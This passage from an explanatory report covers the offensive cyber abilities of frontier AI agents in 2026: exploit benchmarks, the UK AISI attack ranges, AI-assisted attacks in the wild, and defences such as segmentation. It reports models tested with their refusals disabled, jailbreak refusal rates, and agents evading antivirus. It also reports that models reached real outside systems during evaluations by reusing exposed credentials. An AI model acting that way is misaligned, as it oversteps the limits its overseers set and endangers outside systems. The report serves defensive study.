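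In another 69 tasks, Mythos Preview took control through a different flaw from the one it had been given. GPT-5.5 did the same in 90. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby, so fixing one published flaw may not stop an attack.

Some models in that study gave up early because they concluded a flaw was impossible to exploit. In November, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested such judgments by giving two open-weight models up to 2,000 turns on ExploitBench and telling them to continue whenever they stopped. The average number of capabilities per run rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. After calling a capability impossible, DeepSeek achieved it later in the same run in 10.6% of cases, and MiMo did so in 13.7%.

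Longer runs brought diminishing returns. DeepSeek's runs gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Kang and colleagues got further by restarting the model from a summary whenever it kept stopping, and by having that summary record "impossible" as "not yet found". On the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, this raised MiMo's score from 53.3% to 67.0%. MiMo had scored 32.4% when it was allowed to stop at any point. So a model's claim that nobody can exploit a device is weak evidence that the device is safe.

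### Getting lost in AgentCyberRange

ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the agent a known flaw, so they largely skip the first two stages. AgentCyberRange, published in June 2026, includes them. Its web tasks cover 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications. Its other tasks use eight *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for testing attack or defence. The ranges contain 156 machines in total, but only 43 are part of an attack route, and the rest are decoys.

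The best of six agents, GPT-5.5 with Codex, solved an average of 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. The web hints could include which pages were vulnerable and their type of flaw, while the network hints could include a map, the known flaws, and where to find leaked passwords. Missing information therefore explains many of the failures, but even with hints the agent failed at more than half of the tasks.

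On the web tasks, agents mostly failed because they never found the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. An agent that looks only at a shop's front page will miss a flaw that appears after a customer places an order.

Inside the networks, agents wasted much of their effort on machines with no usable weakness, and they tended to stop searching too soon after breaking in. In one range, the intended route began with a company wiki that contained a login for the company's code store. The source code there would have let the agent find a new flaw in another application. Agents got into the wiki but didn't search it properly, so they never found the login. None of the six agents completed this route, and neither did a seventh designed specifically for such attacks.

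Liu and colleagues also tested some defences. When antivirus software deleted an agent's tool, the agent could alter the tool and regain access. But agents repeatedly set off *honeypots* (fake services set up to reveal intruders) and left warnings in the logs, so a human defender might have ended these attacks early.

Results varied a lot between runs. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made exploit on a service and failed, while in another it wrote its own and took over the machine. Across three runs, it solved 28.2% of the web tasks and 43.9% of the network tasks at least once. If all tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have solved about 41% and 68%. The shortfall suggests that some tasks were beyond the agent however often it tried, as in the imaginary case of the five hopeless networks.

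### GPT-6 Astra and hardened targets

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on all of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how the model scored without the safeguards that normally make it refuse to write exploits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, adds results from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. Irregular planted no flaws in those targets.

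| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| V8 flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

OpenAI built the second test, which contains 20 serious flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026), because the older flaws might have appeared in the models' training data. Astra's drop from 100% to 39.0% is consistent with that worry but doesn't show how much of the earlier score came from training data. The newer flaws may be harder, and the two scores may count different things, since ExploitBench can give credit for partial progress while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full code execution. The rise from 5.5% to 39.0% is better evidence of a gain in skill. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. The ExploitGym scores may come from different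 settings than the original study's, so they don't show how much better Astra is than Mythos Preview, which scored 157 out of 898.

On FrontierCyber, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite. Irregular concludes that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In a separate set of long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, but with repeated tries it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

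OpenAI's expert-led tests seem to contradict Irregular's conclusion. Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

Both accounts can be true, because neither company names its targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Irregular's report does describe a browser exploit, but the browser's sandbox was switched off. OpenAI's results show that Astra can defeat some well-protected systems, while Irregular's show that it often can't. By December, Astra had also taken over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

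### What this means for household devices

These experiments mostly attacked browsers, servers and operating systems, and none of them gives a success rate for lamps, cameras or home routers. In the closest example, Irregular reports that Astra analysed the system software of an up-to-date phone and found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. Astra practised on its own data before it touched the target message.

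Two of the applications in AgentCyberRange, OpenRemote and JetLinks, are platforms for managing connected devices. An attacker who took over one might not need a separate exploit for each device, just as DJI's server gave access to thousands of vacuums.

Cheap devices often lack protections that are standard on a laptop, so ExploitGym's results with protections off may apply better to them. But the agents in that test had the source code, which a camera's manufacturer rarely publishes. Models are getting better at working without it. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker would still have to obtain the camera's firmware, which may mean reading it from a chip, and then find a way to reach the camera in the house.

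## Do these barriers stop the strongest AI models?

The strongest AI models of late 2026 can take over at least some well-designed company networks without human help, if they start inside and no security team is watching. The tests that show this did not measure whether the models could break in from the internet or avoid detection by human defenders. So far, real attackers have mostly used AI to exploit old weaknesses faster.

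### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds cyber ranges in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these, The Last Ones, is the 32-step range used in the earlier reliability calculation. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate blocks of addresses joined by routers). According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

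Each run has a limit of 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns whether it has finished the task but gets no hints about partial progress. The paper also reports that, in several fields, models often kept improving as their token limits grew. A model may therefore fail a run only because it ran out of tokens.

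In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck. An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%.

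The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Equipment that accepts commands from anyone who can reach it, such as Modbus controllers, depends on the surrounding network for protection, so this result is a warning to plants that rely on the network alone. It provides little evidence about mechanical safeguards such as pressure valves.

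Both ranges favoured the attacker. AISI had planted weaknesses for the models to find, nobody defended the networks, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, reviewed the design. The work took five months.

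The designers followed many standard defensive practices, including *threat modelling*, which means listing the ways an attacker might get in and planning a defence against each. The network also had automated security controls. Most importantly, it had no planted weakness, whereas AISI had built a way through each of the earlier ranges. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model can find and use a route that nobody intended.

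AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two of the three models could. Constantin adds the times and costs:

| Model | Runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

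An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Both Astra models also did what AISI calls original security research. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. Installing every update protects a network only against flaws that somebody has already reported, and a model that can do its own research may find others.

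GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it usually succeeds against this network. If its true success rate there were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But all twelve runs targeted the same network, so they don't show how often the model would succeed elsewhere. If the network's designers made one unusual mistake, the model could have exploited it in every run.

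AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a number on the difference. Some news coverage claimed that the model had done in five hours what took humans five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model spent five hours breaking into the network, while humans spent five months building it, and that there is no figure for how long human attackers would have needed.

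### What AISI switched off or left out

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. Those safeguards limit what members of the public can do with the models. OpenAI reports that the released GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in *jailbreak* tests, which use disguised or manipulative wording to get forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk requests and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users.

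At a refusal rate of 91.5%, about one disguised request in twelve still gets through. A long attack needs many requests, though, and OpenAI monitors accounts for misuse. These measures don't stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, because they can remove the model's safeguards.

Zero Energy also had no security team to notice an intruder and respond, so the results don't show whether a model could stay hidden, keep its access or cause damage in a working company. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. That gave the models less to search, but also fewer ways in. For instance, there were no employees they could trick into revealing a password. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look up a newly published flaw during the attack.

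AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may be capable of more than this test required. That reasonably describes their abilities, but they might do worse against a real company, where a defender could disconnect them after an hour.

OpenAI classes both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own rating system, and AISI says its results support this. A model qualifies if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second ability, but it can't establish the first because it is a single simulated network.

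### Why starting inside matters

A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start of Zero Energy than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started in the position of an attacker who had already gained a foothold. AISI deliberately started its earlier ranges at the point of initial access.

The error supplied much of the path, one of the four conditions for control. The models could already exchange packets with internal machines, but they still had to find services, obtain credentials or find flaws, and work out which commands would take them further. Their position was like that of an agent on an office laptop. An agent in a distant data centre would first have to get past the company's outer firewall, a step Zero Energy did not test.

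The chance that an attack from the internet succeeds is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of taking over the network from there. If a model always succeeds once inside, the result depends only on the outer barrier. With a 5% chance of getting in, the attack works 5% of the time.

This offers most companies little reassurance. An attacker can get a foothold through a stolen password, a deceived employee or a forgotten server, and one who doesn't care which company they breach can try hundreds. With a 5% chance of success at each company, an attacker who tried 200 would breach about ten. AISI plans to give the next version of the range two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, which should show how much protection the outer barrier adds.

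### What attackers have done with AI

In early 2026, an attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, a common brand among companies, in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon's threat intelligence team, which reported the campaign in February, described the attacker as Russian-speaking and motivated by money. The firewalls had management pages open to the internet and accepted weak passwords without a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves.

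Amazon judged that the attacker had limited technical skill and used AI to write tools and plan attacks on a scale that would otherwise have taken a larger team. After taking over a firewall, the attacker tried to move further into the network behind it. When its machines had current updates and few open ports, these attempts largely failed, and the attacker moved on to easier targets.

Ordinary defences were enough against this attacker, who had plenty of other victims to choose from. A spy who wants one particular company's documents would have more reason to persist. The campaign also predates the release of Mythos Preview and the Astra models.

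Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from several companies reached real outside systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Martin also notes that software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

That had changed by November 24, when the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use *agentic offensive frameworks*, ready-made harnesses that let a model carry out a multi-step attack. Developers originally designed them for *red teams*, which attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. The best known, Artex, was reportedly used in an October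 break-in at the European Commission. Attackers run these frameworks with cheap open-weight models, or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The frameworks search faster and more thoroughly than people do, and in minutes they can find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They are also "noisy", generating a lot of suspicious traffic that makes them easy to detect, but the agency warns that future frameworks may be quieter.

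This evidence is biased, because the NCSC can describe only attacks that somebody noticed, and a more capable model working carefully would be less likely to be noticed.

### The NCSC's December assessment

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published the results. Its assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, is more cautious about what the test proves than its title suggests. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC warned that the results do not prove AI can already reliably break into every well-defended organisation.

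The agency does think it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could take over some British companies' networks. It considers the risk highest for organisations that fall short of two government-backed standards: Cyber Essentials, which covers basic protections, and the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It expects such attacks would probably be detectable. It also says any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date.

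These abilities may not stay with a few companies for long. AISI found that in mid-2026, the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. The NCSC expects comparable models that year.

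A constant gap is only a rough guide, because AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the most recent jumps in ability. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI tested, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

In its annual review, the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Its cyber chief blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can find and exploit.

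### Will a capable enough AI always get in?

Some people conclude from results like these that a sufficiently capable AI will find a way into any system connected to a network. An attacker needs only one route that the defenders have failed to close. Large networks run thousands of programs, and almost any large program contains flaws that nobody has found yet.

Zero Energy supports part of this argument. Experts designed the network carefully, nobody planted a weakness, and two models still found a way through every time they had the chance to finish. The pace of improvement also supports it, since GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, never failed. A company that had tested its network only against Sol could have been wrong about its safety by the end of the year.

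Other evidence doesn't fit a claim about *every* system. In Irregular's tests, described earlier, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest challenges. It might solve some with more time, and later models probably will. But a prediction that some future AI will succeed given unlimited attempts is hard to test and does little to help someone decide how to protect a network this year.

The claim also depends on what "connected" means. A model can search a company network for a careless setting or a programming mistake, but a one-way gateway has no inbound path to find, and a model can't guess a random 128-bit key by reasoning. The argument is therefore strongest for large, complicated networks and weaker for a small device with few services and little code.

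New Zealand's NCSC tells organisations to plan on the assumption that they will be compromised, which calls for monitoring and limits on what an intruder can reach. Neither measure would be worthwhile if barriers made no difference.

### Do familiar defences still work?

The NCSC argues that these barriers do stop the strongest models, saying that best practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen attackers do with AI. The FortiGate campaign fits that claim, because a second login factor or a management page closed to the internet would have kept the attacker out of most of those firewalls. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) likewise says that the new frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not their tactics.

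Zero Energy is the hardest evidence to reconcile with this position, because the network followed many good practices and was still compromised. Defenders of the position can fairly reply that the network lacked a security team, which is one of the familiar defences, and that the setup error gave the models a head start. But the error is also evidence against the position. Specialists spent five months building the network and experts reviewed the design, yet it still allowed more access than the builders intended. An ordinary company with older equipment and a small IT department will make more mistakes.

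Advice to apply every defence fully may therefore be correct but still protect few organisations completely. The NCSC asks a lot of them. Under its priorities, organisations should remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it and put many of the remaining systems behind a login service or a VPN. They should install fixes for exposed systems within hours instead of days. They should take offline any old internet-facing system they can't update or monitor, and until then assume that an attacker may already be in it. Staff should use *passkeys*, which replace the password with a signature from a key on the user's device, so an impostor has no password to ask for.

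Many factories and utilities can't install fixes that quickly, because an update may require stopping the plant. Ampyx Cyber argues that these operators should concentrate on limiting how much of their equipment is reachable from the internet, since that is the one part of the timetable they control. If no packet from outside can reach a pump controller, an attacker on the internet can't exploit any flaw in it, old or new, without first getting into another machine that can reach it.

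The NCSC's November evidence comes mainly from attackers using cheap models and ready-made tools. It shows that good practice stops most current attacks. The agency's December assessment leaves open whether good practice will also stop attackers who have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How much AI helps defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with the NCSC, describes using AI to strengthen systems in advance, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response.

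Good evidence already supports the first, including the Firefox project described earlier and the record rate of software fixes over the summer. In November, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reported a similar result for connected devices. A company that checks its own software has advantages over an outsider, because it has the source code and can test a copy as often as it likes without setting off an alarm. For now, companies with access to the best closed models also have a few months before open-weight models catch up.

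However, finding a flaw doesn't protect a device until the fix reaches it. Mozilla can update most copies of Firefox within days, but the maker of a cheap camera may have stopped issuing updates or gone out of business, in which case the discovery mostly helps attackers. AI may therefore widen the security gap between well-maintained products and abandoned ones.

Automatic detection and response are harder. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gives two reasons in the September post that Martin describes. First, an attacking agent gets a clear signal because its exploit either works or doesn't, while a defending agent often can't determine whether it has stopped an attack or whether there was one. Second, a defending agent's mistakes harm the systems it is protecting. A bad firewall rule can shut down a business as effectively as an intruder, so a person has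 to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. This review slows the response, whereas the attacker's agent can act without waiting for approval.

Chismon concludes that AI will favour attackers for now, and that organisations cannot yet rely on automated defence. The NCSC still expects automated defence to become useful and is building a system called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. It advises judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those measures, software could reasonably disconnect one camera that had started scanning the network, since the owner can reconnect it in a minute, but a person would need to decide whether to disconnect a hospital's patient records.

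According to RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, if both sides have comparable AI tools for finding flaws, the advantage will move to areas where people still add something the tools don't. Its examples include insiders and operations that combine hacking with physical action. An employee who can plug a cable into an isolated network would become more valuable to an attacker as other routes closed.

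### What segmentation and authentication still do

CISA (2024) describes how its human red team, working with permission, took complete control of one part of a US federal agency's network. The team could not get from there into the part that ran Windows because it had no credentials for it. In a parallel effort, the team got into the Windows network through *phishing*, which means tricking people with deceptive messages. There it found unsecured administrator credentials that let it move freely. It eventually took over the most sensitive systems and continued into a partner organisation's network.

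The team lacked the credentials for one route into the Windows network, but it was also working on another. The second route worked because someone was tricked by a message and someone had left passwords unprotected. If the administrator accounts had been better protected, the team would have needed a different route.

Every extra step gives the defenders another opportunity to notice. Suppose they have a small, independent chance of spotting each one. Their chance of spotting at least one step in the attack is then:

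| Chance of noticing each step | Attack of 10 steps | Attack of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 28% |
| 2% | 18% | 48% |
| 5% | 40% | 81% |

The steps in a real intrusion are not independent, and an intruder with an administrator's password may look like an administrator at every step. CISA's red team went unnoticed throughout the first phase of its operation, despite all the steps it took. Segmentation creates places to put alarms, but someone has to install and monitor them.

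Current models don't seem to have become much better at evading detection. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. These tests didn't cover whole attacks, but the results are consistent with the NCSC's description of noisy frameworks and with AgentCyberRange, where agents set off honeypots.

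An alarm is useful only if someone responds before the attack is over. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours, so an attack that began at 6 p.m., when staff left, would typically end around 9:30 the next morning. The fastest run would have finished before midnight. A company that checks its alerts only during office hours could therefore lose its network overnight, even if the first alert arrived within minutes. More barriers would help such a company by slowing the attack, and it would also help to authorize a person or software to disconnect machines at night.

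Usually nobody monitors a home network, so detection adds little, and dividing the network helps mainly by leaving an attacker fewer paths between devices. In the divided network described earlier, an attacker who takes over the camera can open a connection only to the file server, and only to upload video. To reach the laptop, the attacker would have to exploit a flaw in the server's upload service and then get around the rule that stops the server from contacting the laptop. On a flat network, the same attacker could immediately try every service on every device. A capable model might still find a way through the divided network, but it would have far fewer programs in which to look for flaws.
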